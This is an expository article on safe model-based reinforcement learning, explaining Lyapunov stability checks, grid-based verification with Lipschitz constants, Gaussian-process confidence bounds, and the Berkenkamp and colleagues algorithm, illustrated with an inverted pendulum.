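# Safe model-based reinforcement learning with Lyapunov stability checks, and why checking on a grid scales poorly with dimension

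## Safe exploration and the stability concepts behind it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trying actions, observing what follows, and shifting towards the actions that bring more reward (or less cost, which is reward with the sign reversed). This has worked very well in games such as Atari's, where playing badly only loses points. Physical machines are harder because a controller that is still learning has to try actions whose effects it cannot predict, and some errors are permanent. For example, a program learning to fly a helicopter may destroy it and be unable to continue learning.

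Safe model-based reinforcement learning learns a predictive model of the machine and tries only actions from which the model predicts the machine can still recover. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, presented an algorithm that certifies recovery by checking a Lyapunov function, a tool from nineteenth-century stability theory, on a grid of states. The grid limits the method because the number of points to check grows very fast with the number of quantities that describe the machine.

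### Exploring without breaking the machine

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed safe exploration among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. They argued that every learning agent must sometimes take actions that look worse than its current best option in order to learn about them. Common exploration methods ignore danger. Epsilon-greedy exploration occasionally picks an action at random, and R-max treats anything untried as if it were good. More sophisticated exploration could do more harm, since consistently following a bad plan can take an agent further into danger than scattered random moves would.

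Engineers often need only a hard-coded override, such as a rule that makes a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. For an agent that runs a power grid, Amodei and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could list every failure in advance. A year later, Berkenkamp and colleagues cited their paper in support of the remark that safety in reinforcement learning was still largely an open problem. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still call safe exploration a fundamental challenge.

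*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments, defines safe exploration as respecting safety constraints during initial learning as well as in normal operation. Many algorithms that handle constraints fail this requirement because, as Vignola and colleagues point out, they ensure safety only once learning has converged and may violate the constraints before then.

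One good definition of safety is the ability to return. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that the guarantees of most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, so every mistake can eventually be undone. A helicopter violates this assumption because it cannot recover from a crash. Novice pilots of model helicopters seem to understand this without theory, and at first they fly low enough to cut the engine and still land safely. Moldovan and Abbeel formalize this habit by defining exploration as safe if, whenever someone stops the experiment, a return policy brings the machine home with at least a chosen probability.

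They also showed that looser definitions of safety can classify unsafe exploration as safe. If a robot knows that one of two routes leads home but not which one, setting out is unsafe because the robot has no single return policy it can rely on.

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) tested their method on a simulated rover exploring a 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars. A version that did not check whether the rover could return soon got stuck at a spot with no safe path to its next target. The full method covered over 80% of the area the rover could safely reach.

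Safe exploration requires some prior knowledge, because an agent that can only find out whether an action is catastrophic by trying it can do no better than guess. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) discusses this as the "Heaven or Hell problem" and concludes that any meaningful guarantee needs some extra assumption. The 2017 paper makes fairly strong assumptions: a starting policy that already works close to the resting state, dynamics that do not change abruptly, and a statistical model whose error bars can be trusted. These are often plausible for a robot arm with a decent physics model, but the assumption of gradual change is much harder to defend for a machine that makes and breaks contact with the ground.

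### A pendulum in the language of control

The standard small example is the inverted pendulum, a weight on a rod with a motor at the pivot that has to keep the rod upright. Two numbers describe it at any moment, the angle ψ from the upright position and the angular velocity. Together they make up the state x. (The angle alone would not do, since a rod that leans at 10 degrees may be on its way up or on its way down.) The action u is the torque of the motor. Berkenkamp and colleagues use this equation of motion:

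m l² ψ″ = m g l sin ψ − λ ψ′ + u

Here m is the mass, l is the length of the rod, g is the gravitational acceleration and λ is a friction coefficient. Primes denote time derivatives. Gravity pulls the rod away from upright, friction slows it, and the motor applies the torque the controller commands.

A digital controller reads its sensors and sets the torque at regular intervals, say a hundred times a second, and holds the torque constant in between. It is therefore natural to replace the equation with a rule for a single interval:

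x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

The index t counts time intervals, and the function f is the discrete-time dynamics. For the pendulum, f adds about a hundredth of the angular velocity to the angle, and about a hundredth of the angular acceleration to the angular velocity. A policy π is a rule that picks the action from the state, u = π(x), such as "push back in proportion to the lean and the speed". When the policy is fixed, the next state depends only on the current state, and the system x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))) is called the closed-loop system.

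An equilibrium is a state that the closed-loop system never leaves once it is there. The pendulum is at an equilibrium when it is upright and motionless with zero torque, and by convention this state is the origin, x = 0. This equilibrium is unstable without a controller, since the slightest draught topples the rod. The stronger property needed here is asymptotic stability, which Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018) define in two parts in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*. First, for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that any trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. Second, every trajectory that starts close enough converges to the equilibrium. For the pendulum, this means that a small nudge causes only a small wobble, which dies out.

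A region of attraction is a set of states from which the closed-loop system converges to the equilibrium without leaving the set. It determines how big a nudge the pendulum can take, and its size depends on the policy and the strength of the motor. Consider a weight of 0.2 kilograms on a light rod of half a metre, with a motor that gives at most 0.5 newton metres. Gravity's torque is then about 0.98 × sin ψ newton metres, so if the rod is at rest and leans by more than about 31 degrees, full torque cannot hold it and it falls under every policy. Ignoring friction, the same rod at only 20 degrees also falls under every policy if it is moving outwards faster than about 45 degrees per second. For a policy that never lets the rod fall, the region of attraction is thus a patch within these limits in the plane of angle and angular velocity, and for a poor policy the patch may be very small.

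Berkenkamp and colleagues define safety by the region of attraction. Exploratory actions must not drive the system out of it, and changes to the policy must not shrink it. This is difficult because the region is not known beforehand and depends on the policy, so updating the policy also changes where it is safe to collect data.

### Lyapunov's theorem

Simulation cannot strictly determine whether a state belongs to the region of attraction, because convergence is defined over infinite time. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced a method that avoids this problem in his 1892 thesis. Most textbooks present it for continuous time, and Mei and Bullo (2017) note in *LaSalle Invariance Principle for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* that one classic textbook leaves the discrete-time case to a few exercises. A controller that acts at intervals needs the discrete-time version, which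 is if anything easier to prove.

A Lyapunov function v assigns a number to every state. It is continuous, zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at every step of the closed-loop system. The idea is modeled on energy, as in a hanging pendulum with its motor off and friction at the pivot. The pendulum's kinetic plus potential energy, measured from the lowest point, is zero when the weight hangs still. Any swing makes this energy positive, and friction reduces it over each time interval.

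The level set V(c) contains all states at which v is at most c. For the hanging pendulum that means every combination of angle and speed with energy up to c. The theorem, in the form that Berkenkamp and colleagues use, is short:

If v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x) for every state x in V(c) other than the equilibrium, then V(c) is a region of attraction.

The inequality is the decrease condition. The dynamics, the policy and v must also be continuous, and V(c) must be closed and bounded. The proof has two steps.

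A system that starts in V(c) stays there. If x is in V(c), then v(x) ≤ c. The decrease condition makes v smaller at the next state, so that state is also in V(c), and the same argument applies to every later state. Control theorists call such a set invariant. V(c) must include every state with v at most c, even in distant regions, because a discrete-time system jumps from one state to the next and could otherwise land in a low-value region that the definition left out.

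To prove convergence, we use the fact that v keeps falling along a trajectory and cannot go below zero, so its values approach some limit ℓ. Suppose ℓ were greater than zero. The trajectory would then stay in the set of states with v between ℓ and c, which is closed and bounded and does not contain the equilibrium. The drop v(x) − v(f(x, π(x))) is continuous and positive on this set, so it has a smallest value γ > 0. But if v falls by at least γ at every step, it goes below ℓ after finitely many steps, which contradicts the choice of ℓ. Hence ℓ = 0, and since v is zero only at the equilibrium, the state converges to it. Bof and colleagues give essentially this argument. It needs the smallest drop γ because a quantity can keep falling without approaching zero. For example, a quantity that starts at 2 and loses a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, never gets below 1.

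The hanging pendulum also shows why the size of c matters. With the weight and rod from above, the pendulum has about 1.96 joules of energy when balanced exactly upright, and friction removes none of it while the pendulum stands still. The decrease condition therefore holds throughout V(c) for every c below 1.96 joules (counting angles that differ by a full turn as the same angle), but fails at the upright state once c reaches that value.

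The theorem reduces a question about infinite time to a question about one step, which can be answered by comparing v before and after the step. The decrease condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability, so if it fails for a particular v, the system may still be stable and v may be a bad choice. Someone also has to find a suitable v. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest energy as a good candidate for mechanical systems, but plain mechanical energy does not work for the upright pendulum, because gravitational potential energy is highest in that position.

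Near an equilibrium, there is a standard way to construct a Lyapunov function. One approximates the closed-loop system by a linear one, x(t+1) = A x(t). If all eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in absolute value, one can pick any positive definite matrix Q, solve AᵀPA − P = −Q for P, and use v(x) = xᵀPx. Bof and colleagues prove that this v also works for the original nonlinear system in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, but the proof gives no useful estimate of its size. To find out whether the pendulum can lean by 2 degrees or by 25, one has to test the decrease condition further from the equilibrium.

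### Lipschitz continuity

That test runs into a plain obstacle, namely that a level set contains infinitely many states and a computer can evaluate only finitely many. To conclude anything about the states in between, one needs a limit on how fast things change. A function h has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs x and y,

|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L × |x − y|

where the bars measure distance. Gravity's torque on the example pendulum, 0.98 × sin ψ, has L = 0.98 newton metres per radian. At 0.30 radians it is 0.29. At 0.35 radians it can therefore differ from 0.29 by at most 0.98 × 0.05, or about 0.05, so it must lie between 0.24 and 0.34 (the true value is just under 0.34). The same arithmetic can settle a sign. If a quantity with L = 2 equals −0.5 at some state, it is negative at every state closer than 0.25, and no further evaluation is necessary. At a distance of 0.4 the bound allows anything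 up to +0.3, and the question is open again.

A function's Lipschitz constant L depends on the region. The function x² has L = 2 between −1 and 1 but L = 20 between −10 and 10, and a constant that holds everywhere in a big region can be much larger than necessary over most of it. Some functions, such as any with a jump, have no Lipschitz constant. Berkenkamp and colleagues require one for both the dynamics and the policy, because in a discontinuous system even a slight change of policy can lead to drastically different behaviour. Certain kinds of neural network policies meet this requirement.

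### Learning the dynamics

So far, the function f has been given. In reinforcement learning it is at least partly unknown, and methods are broadly either model-free or model-based. Model-free methods never build an explicit description of f. They adjust the policy directly, learn an estimate of how good each state or action is, or do both. Model-based methods use the data to estimate f and then optimise the policy against the estimate. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, draws this distinction and notes that model-based control has traditionally supplied the guarantees, while reinforcement learning has supplied the adaptability. A model is useful for safe exploration because it can predict where an action leads before anyone tries the action on the machine.

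The learner also needs to know how far to trust each prediction. A model fitted to data from a nearly upright pendulum will still produce a prediction for a pendulum at 40 degrees, but that prediction may be badly wrong. The learner therefore uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that defines a probability distribution over functions. Once fitted to data, it gives a mean μ at every input, which is its best prediction, and a standard deviation σ, which measures how uncertain that prediction is.

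For illustration, suppose the learner has tried a few dozen torques with the rod within 5 degrees of upright. For a start at 4 degrees, the process might predict an angular velocity of 0.30 radians per second after the next interval, with σ = 0.01. For a start at 40 degrees, σ might be 0.8, and the mean would mostly reflect the designer's initial guess. New measurements shrink σ near the states where the learner took them. Because the process treats nearby inputs as related, they also shrink σ somewhat at states the pendulum has not visited yet, so the learner can find out about a risky state from measurements at safe states near it. This depends on assumptions about how smooth the true dynamics are, and if those are wrong, σ can be small where the prediction is far off.

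## Checking a fixed controller at finitely many points

A finite check is easiest to understand when the dynamics f, the policy π and a candidate Lyapunov function v are all known, and the only question is whether v decreases at every step throughout some region. Bobiti and Lazar (2016) developed such a check in *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems*. In *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) applied the same idea to a system whose dynamics are partly unknown. Both papers keep the policy fixed, whereas the 2017 algorithm also improves it.

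### The grid test

Write F(x) = v(f(x, π(x))) − v(x) for the change in v over one step, so that the decrease condition is F(x) < 0. Lay a grid over the region so that every state is at most τ away from its nearest grid point, and suppose F has Lipschitz constant L. For any state x with nearest grid point z,

F(x) ≤ F(z) + L × |x − z| ≤ F(z) + Lτ

If F(z) < −Lτ at every grid point z, then F(x) < 0 at every state x in between, because F differs by at most Lτ between x and the nearest grid point. The check therefore requires v to fall by more than Lτ at each grid point, which ensures that v also falls at the states the program never evaluates.

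One usually computes L from the Lipschitz constants of v and the closed-loop system, L_v and L_f. Per unit of distance between present states, v at the next state can change by at most L_v × L_f, and v at the present state by at most L_v. Adding the two gives L = L_v (L_f + 1). This bound is always valid but often too large, because the two changes may partly cancel.

A system with one state variable shows both effects. Take the closed loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) on the interval from −1 to 1, with v(x) = x². Then F(x) = 0.25x² − x² = −0.75x², which is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, x = 0. On this interval L_v = 2 and L_f = 0.5, so the composed constant is 2 × (0.5 + 1) = 3. The true constant is the steepest slope of F, which is 1.5.

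With 100 grid points at ±0.01, ±0.03 and so on up to ±0.99, τ = 0.01. If L = 3, a point passes when 0.75x² > 0.03, or |x| > 0.2. The twenty points closest to the equilibrium fail, even though v falls at all of them. Using the true constant lowers the limit to 0.14, but the points closest to the equilibrium still fail.

### The gap around the equilibrium

No choice of τ closes this gap. A state at the equilibrium stays there, so F(0) = 0, and by Lipschitz continuity F(z) is never below −L × |z|. A grid point closer to the equilibrium than τ therefore cannot pass, however good the controller is. The gap is usually much wider than τ, because for a smooth system v falls only by about m|x|² near the equilibrium, for some constant m. The test then passes only at distances greater than √(Lτ/m) from the equilibrium, which in the example is √(0.03/0.75) = 0.2. A grid with a hundred times as many points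 would shrink the gap only tenfold, to 0.02.

Bobiti and Lazar fill the gap with a second Lyapunov function. They linearise the system at the equilibrium, solve the matrix equation from the previous section, and look for a small level set on which the resulting quadratic function is also a Lyapunov function for the true, nonlinear system. If this set covers the gap, the two functions together prove stability. As in the proof of Lyapunov's theorem, a trajectory that starts further out enters the set after finitely many steps, and the second function then guarantees that it stays there and converges.

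If the gap is not filled, the test shows only that a trajectory starting outside the gap reaches it in finitely many steps. It doesn't show what happens next, and in discrete time the system could even jump from the gap to a state outside V(c). If one can show separately that a single step from the gap never leaves V(c), then V(c) is invariant, so the system stays there forever. It returns to the gap whenever it leaves the gap, but it need not come to rest. For example, a pendulum could tremble around the upright position indefinitely. This weaker result may be enough for safety, and Bobiti and Lazar mention it as the fallback when no local Lyapunov function is found.

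### The edge of the level set

The check can also miss states at the outer edge of the level set. The theorem needs the decrease condition on the complete level set, whose edge usually cuts through grid cells. Suppose neighbouring grid points lie at 0.90 and 0.92, τ is 0.01, and the level set ends at 0.915. The states between 0.91 and 0.915 belong to the level set, but their nearest grid point, 0.92, lies outside it. If a program tests only the grid points inside the level set, a pass at 0.90 guarantees the decrease only up to 0.91. Between 0.91 and 0.915, v could rise and the system could leave the level set. The check therefore has to include every cell that the level set touches, even if the cell's centre lies outside.

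Bobiti and Lazar avoid the problem by choosing the level set after sorting the cells into those that passed and those that failed. For each failed cell that borders the passed region, they compute a lower bound on the Lyapunov function over the cell. They do the same along the outer boundary of the search region, since a level set could also extend past it. The smallest of these bounds is a level c whose level set avoids all the failed cells.

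### Local constants and smaller boxes

Instead of using a single constant for the whole region, Bobiti and Lazar compute separate constants for each sample point z and the box around it. The constant a is the size of the gradient of F at z. The constant b bounds the effect of curvature inside the box, and they obtain it by interval arithmetic, which computes guaranteed bounds on a formula over a whole range of inputs. With δ for the half-width of the box, the test becomes

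F(z) < −(aδ + b)

The theorem also covers some discontinuous systems. If the dynamics switch abruptly inside the box, the bracket includes an extra term for the largest jump.

The program starts with one box around the whole region. When a box fails, the program halves it along each axis and tests the smaller boxes, of which there are four in two dimensions and eight in three. It stops splitting at a minimum size. The boxes don't have to be cubes, which helps when one state variable has a much wider range than another.

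In the example with F(x) = −0.75x², a is 1.5|z| and b is 0.75δ², so a box passes if δ is below about 0.41 × |z|. The box from 0.5 to 1 passes without being split, and so do the boxes from 0.25 to 0.5, from 0.125 to 0.25, and so on towards zero. The table below compares the checks on this system.

| Check | Boxes or points tested | Gap left on each side of the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, composed constant 3 | 100 | 0.20 |
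| Grid, true constant 1.5 | 100 | 0.14 |
| Finer grid, composed constant 3 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| Grid, local constants | 100 | 0.02 |
| Repeated halving, local constants | 27 | 0.016 |

Most of the benefit comes from the local constants, which shrink along with F towards the equilibrium. Even with local constants, a region around the equilibrium remains unverified, because any box that contains the equilibrium fails the check.

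Bobiti and Lazar also relax what they ask of v. Finding a function that falls at every single step is hard, so they start from a simple quadratic v and only require it to be lower after M steps than at the start. Write G for one step of the closed-loop system and G^M for M steps. They then define

W(x) = v(x) + v(G(x)) + … + v(G^(M−1)(x))

When the system moves one step, each term of W shifts by one place, so all but two terms cancel and W changes by v(G^M(x)) − v(x). This difference is negative by assumption, so W decreases at every step and is a proper Lyapunov function. If the check fails for one M, the program repeats it with a larger one.

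They demonstrate the method on four systems, two with two state variables and two with three. The first is

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁ + x₁² − x₂²

x₂(t+1) = −0.5x₂ + x₁²

on a rectangle of 2 by 2.6. With M = 4 and a minimum size of 0.02, the program tested 2,012 sample points, against 3,191 for the version with cubes in their earlier paper, *A sampling approach to finding Lyapunov functions for nonlinear discrete-time systems* (2016). A disc of radius 0.1 from the linearised system filled the gap. The certified level was 9.29, and the failed boxes determined it (the boundary of the rectangle would have allowed 11.46). When Bobiti and Lazar simulated the system from the failed points, most trajectories went to other equilibria, so in this case most of the failures were real and not artefacts of a coarse check.

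Coarse boxes lowered the level they could certify for their second system, which switches between two rules of motion. With a minimum box size of 0.1, they certified a level of 2.32, while the largest level set that fitted into the checked region had a level of 2.81. The third system has three state variables, and the region they certified for it included states that an earlier published estimate had missed.

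The fourth example is a simplified engine controller that should keep the air-to-fuel ratio within 10% of its best value. Some boxes failed at the minimum size, and Bobiti and Lazar checked those with fmincon, a numerical optimiser in Matlab. They also used fmincon to confirm the local Lyapunov functions in the other examples. Fmincon searches for a local optimum and can miss a worse point elsewhere, so these parts of the certificates are weaker than those that rest on interval arithmetic.

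The number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Each box has its own constants, so many processors can test boxes in parallel, which reduces the running time but not the total amount of computation.

### When part of the dynamics is unknown

Berkenkamp and colleagues' 2016 paper deals with a system in continuous time,

ẋ = f(x, u) + g(x, u)

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. The engineer knows f, which might be a simplified physics model, but does not know g, which contains everything the model gets wrong. The policy is fixed, so both parts depend on the state alone. In continuous time the decrease condition says that the rate of change of the Lyapunov function is negative:

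V̇(x) = V′(x) × (f(x) + g(x)) < 0

Here V′ is the slope of V (for several state variables, its gradient). A Gaussian process fitted to measurements of g gives a Gaussian prediction for g(x) at each state x, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). Everything else in the formula is known once x is fixed. Multiplying a Gaussian variable by a known number, or adding a known number to it, leaves it Gaussian, so V̇(x) is Gaussian with mean V′(x)(f(x) + μ(x)) and standard deviation |V′(x)|σ(x).

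For example, let V′ = 2, f = −0.5, μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.05 at some state. Then V̇ has mean −0.8 and standard deviation 0.1, so the upper bound two standard deviations above the mean is −0.6, which is still negative. With σ = 0.4 the mean would be the same, but the upper bound would be +0.8, and the state could not count as safe until the learner had better data. The calculation is this simple only in continuous time. In discrete time g sits inside the nonlinear function V, and V of a Gaussian quantity is generally not Gaussian.

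The test combines the statistical error with the error from the grid. Let u(x) be the upper confidence bound, which is the mean of V̇ plus a multiplier √β times its standard deviation. A level set V(c) passes if

u(x) < −Lτ

at all grid points inside it, where L is now a Lipschitz constant of V̇. The program looks for the largest c that passes. Because a larger level set contains all the smaller ones, increasing c can only add grid points that might fail. A binary search is therefore enough: try a value halfway between the largest c known to pass and the smallest known to fail, and repeat.

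Taken literally, this rule would reject every level set with a grid point at the equilibrium, where V̇ = 0. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that V̇ is negative on a small initial safe set S₀, except at the equilibrium itself. The rule is workable only if the points of S₀ count as passed, as they do in a variant in their appendix.

The rule also tests only grid points inside V(c), but its margin is ordinarily large enough to cover states near the edge. Every state is within τ/2 of a grid point, and the rule requires a margin of Lτ, twice what that distance needs. Suppose each state of V(c) lies in some ball of radius τ/2 that fits inside V(c), as is true of an ellipse that is large compared with τ. The grid point nearest to the ball's centre is inside that ball, and therefore inside V(c), and is at most τ from the state, so the margin there covers the state. A level set with sharp corners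 would need extra checks.

After computing the safe set, the learner measures g at the state in the set where σ is largest, updates the Gaussian process and repeats the search for c. New measurements lower the upper confidence bound, so more grid points pass the check and the safe set can grow. More data reduce the uncertainty about g but not the margin, which shrinks with a finer grid (smaller τ).

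The method assumes the system can reach the chosen state without leaving the region of attraction. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that any steering method works if it switches back to the policy π at the edge of the safe set, and that in practice the learner should choose only reachable states. For the variant in the appendix, they also prove that after finitely many measurements the learner finds at least the region it could have certified given V̇ to within an error ε. The number of measurements in this guarantee grows with the number of grid points in the region, so a finer grid also weakens the guarantee.

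### A simulated pendulum

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kilograms, a length of 0.5 metres and a friction coefficient of 0.05. They limited the torque so that the pendulum could not recover from a lean of more than 30 degrees. The learner's prior model was a linear approximation around the upright position that omitted friction and understated the mass by 0.05 kilograms. They used this model to compute a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort, and its quadratic Lyapunov function.

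The initial safe set contained leans up to 5 degrees at speeds up to 10 degrees per second. The experiment used τ = 0.002 and a multiplier √β of 2 throughout. After 100 measurements, the estimated region lay inside the true region of attraction. It was smaller than the true region because of the margin Lτ, and a finer grid would have enlarged the estimate. The region computed from the prior model alone was larger than the true one, so an engineer who trusted that model would have counted some unrecoverable states as safe.

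The run shows that the procedure can correct a model that errs on the dangerous side. But it is one simulation of a system with two state variables, and its constants did not come from the theory. The multiplier was conventional, and L came from local values that hold with high probability under the Gaussian process model.

### What the confidence bound assumes

For the safety statement to hold with probability 1 − δ, the true g has to lie within √β standard deviations of the predicted mean at every state and after every measurement. The probability refers to the noise in the measurements, while g itself is a fixed function. Berkenkamp and colleagues take the required multiplier from earlier work on optimising unknown functions:

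β_n = 2B_g + 300 γ_n log³(n/δ)

B_g is a bound on the norm of g in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The kernel of a Gaussian process gives how strongly the values at two inputs are related, and the associated space consists of functions that are weighted sums of copies of the kernel. The norm measures how wiggly a function is relative to the kernel. For example, if a function must equal +1 at one point and −1 at another, and the kernel gives the two points a correlation of 0, the smallest possible norm is 1.4. With a correlation of 0.9, the function has to change much faster than would be expected under the kernel, and the smallest norm is 4.5.

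The information capacity γ_n is the most information that n measurements could give about g. For common kernels it grows more slowly than n, so the learner still makes progress even though the multiplier increases with the data.

This formula gives very large values. For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, log³(n/δ) is about 439, so √β would be about 363 even if γ_n were only 1. The simulation used √β = 2. With a multiplier in the hundreds, the safe set would hardly grow, which explains why people replace the formula with a small constant.

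Berkenkamp and colleagues use B_g both to set the width of the confidence intervals and to derive the Lipschitz constant of g, which goes into L. If B_g is too small, the confidence intervals are too narrow, and the margin between grid points may be too small as well.

### Better multipliers

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, pointed out that using constant multipliers removes the theoretical guarantee, and listed the 2016 paper and the 2017 reinforcement learning paper among those that do so. They replaced the information capacity, which is a worst case over all possible measurements, with a quantity computed from the measurements taken. The new multiplier is the norm bound B plus a term for the noise. In tests with 50 measurements it was between 4.2 and 5.0, depending on the kernel and δ, and the true function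 stayed within the bounds in all repetitions. So a rigorous multiplier can be about twice the customary 2, instead of a hundred times as large, provided that B is known and small.

The kernel also has to be suitable. Kernels typically have a length scale, the distance over which function values remain similar. Fiedler and colleagues proved that, for a common type of kernel, the bounds remain valid if the assumed length scale is too short. When they assumed a length scale that was too long, 0.5 instead of the true 0.2, 6 of 50 test functions broke the bounds more often than the permitted 1% of the time. They also derived a wider bound that tolerates a wrong kernel. It contained every function, but the usual scaling of the kernel keeps these functions between −2 and 2, and the bound's average width was about 95, which makes it practically useless for certifying a decrease.

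Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measured how often bounds with a multiplier of 2 fail. They generated 100 random functions of norm 10 and drew 10,000 data sets for each. On average, the true function violated the bounds somewhere for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, though this number varied greatly between functions. They then ran SafeOpt, an algorithm meant to tune parameters by trying only safe values, 10,000 times on one such function, and it tried an unsafe value in 2,862 runs.

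These rates probably do not apply to the pendulum. The 2021 formula would give a multiplier above 10 for functions of norm 10, so 2 was far too small. In the test of the bounds, the measurements also came from only a quarter of the interval where the bounds had to hold. But an engineer who does not know the norm cannot tell whether a given machine is more like the pendulum or these test functions. The Mars rover simulation described earlier also used a multiplier of 2.

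### Unknown norms and Lipschitz constants

In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue that nobody can currently derive B, the bound on the norm, from the kind of knowledge engineers have, such as masses, friction coefficients and speed limits. *PACSBO* (2024) points out that guessing too high a bound makes the learner overly cautious, while guessing too low a bound can make it unsafe.

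Much recent work still assumes a known norm bound B but improves the results derived from it. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) assumes such a bound for every component of the dynamics. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, derived tight bounds for functions with several outputs, which suits dynamics with several state variables. In *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026), the choice of error bound clearly changed how often a safe controller succeeded on the same task. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) gives an error bound for faster approximate models, which also requires B. Ten years after the 2016 paper, the multiplier is much less of a problem, but the need to know a norm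 bound is still a problem.

Others try to estimate the norm from data. Finitely many measurements give only a lower bound, since the function could vary more between them. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) estimates the norm from how this bound rises as the samples get denser. For certain kernels, the function's smoothness determines how fast the bound levels off, so the method fits a curve to the rising values and uses the curve's limit as the estimate. It needs noise-free measurements, safe access to the function, and a function somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. It also doesn't cover the popular Gaussian kernel. The method could work for a function that engineers can evaluate on a computer, but a learner that does not yet know where it can safely measure cannot supply the samples.

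LoSBO, an algorithm Fiedler and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids the norm altogether by basing safety only on a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the noise. If a measurement at x gives y, the true value there is at least y − E, and at a distance d from x it is at least y − E − Ld. The algorithm tries only points where this lower bound is above the safety threshold. The Gaussian process still guides the search, so a badly chosen multiplier makes the search less efficient but does not affect safety.

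This requires knowing L, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that L is also unknown and about as hard to estimate as the norm. Estimating L from measurements on the machine is circular, because those measurements would already have to be safe. Fiedler and colleagues reply that L at least has a clear physical meaning, as a limit on how fast something can change, and that engineers can derive it from physics or a detailed simulation. This seems right for a pendulum, where plausible ranges for mass, length and friction limit every slope in the equation of motion. It is less convincing for the function g in the 2016 paper, which by definition contains the effects the engineer's equations leave out.

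## The 2017 reinforcement learning algorithm, step by step

The 2017 algorithm by Berkenkamp and colleagues improves the policy in a loop, whereas both finite checks described so far leave it unchanged. In each round, the program uses its current model to find the actions that decrease v at each grid state, chooses a policy that takes such actions, and certifies the largest level set it can for that policy. It then performs one experiment inside that level set and adds the measurement to the model.

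Their theorems describe an idealised version of this loop that is too hard to compute exactly, so they ran a simplified version on a simulated pendulum.

### What the algorithm starts with

The algorithm splits the dynamics into a known and an unknown part:

x(t+1) = f(x, u) = h(x, u) + g(x, u)

As in the 2016 paper, the engineer supplies the known part, here called h, and g is the error in h. But g now depends on the action as well as the state, so the learner can also predict the effect of actions that its current policy would not take.

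Suppose, for example, that an engineer believes the next state of a one-variable system is x + u, so the state stays constant when u = 0. The next state is actually 1.2x + u, so without any action the state moves away from zero by 20% per step. Then h(x, u) = x + u and g(x, u) = 0.2x. To measure g, the learner applies an action u in a state x, observes the next state with some noise, and subtracts h(x, u). Each experiment gives q such measurements for a system with q state variables.

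The theory needs a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics. Berkenkamp and colleagues measure distance by adding the absolute differences in the state variables and actions. In the example, h has the constant 1 and g has the constant 0.2, so f has L_f = 1.2. Changing either x or u by 0.1 changes the next state by at most 0.12. All policies the algorithm considers must also share a Lipschitz constant L_π. With the policy π = −0.7x, L_π is 0.7 and the example becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x, the closed-loop system from the previous section.

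The statistical model has to be well calibrated. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state is within β_n σ_n(x, u) of the predicted next state μ_n(x, u) simultaneously for every state x, action u and number of measurements n. When the state has several variables, σ_n is the sum of their standard deviations.

Finally, the engineer supplies a Lyapunov function v and an initial policy π₀. The slope of v must be nonzero everywhere except at the equilibrium, so that v has no separate dips and every level set is in one piece. The initial policy must stabilise the system in some small set of states around the equilibrium, but can behave in any way outside that set. The engineer could derive this policy from the prior model h, since most physical models are accurate near the state they were built for.

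### A bound on the next value of v

The learner predicts the next state, but the decrease condition is about v at the next state. Since v at a Gaussian prediction is generally not Gaussian, Berkenkamp and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant L_v of v to get from one to the other. If the true next state is within βσ of the prediction μ, then v at the true next state is within L_v βσ of v(μ). The confidence interval for v(f(x, u)) is therefore

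v(μ(x, u)) ± L_v β σ(x, u)

This works for any calibrated model, whether or not its errors are Gaussian. But L_v bounds how fast v can change in any direction, so the interval is wider than it needs to be if v hardly changes in the direction in which the model is uncertain.

Suppose that v = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, so L_v = 2, and that the model predicts the example system correctly with βσ = 0.02 everywhere. At x = 0.51, the policy −0.7x leads to a predicted next state of 0.255, where v is 0.065. The interval for the next value of v runs from 0.025 to 0.105. The present value is 0.260, so v must fall at this state if the model is calibrated.

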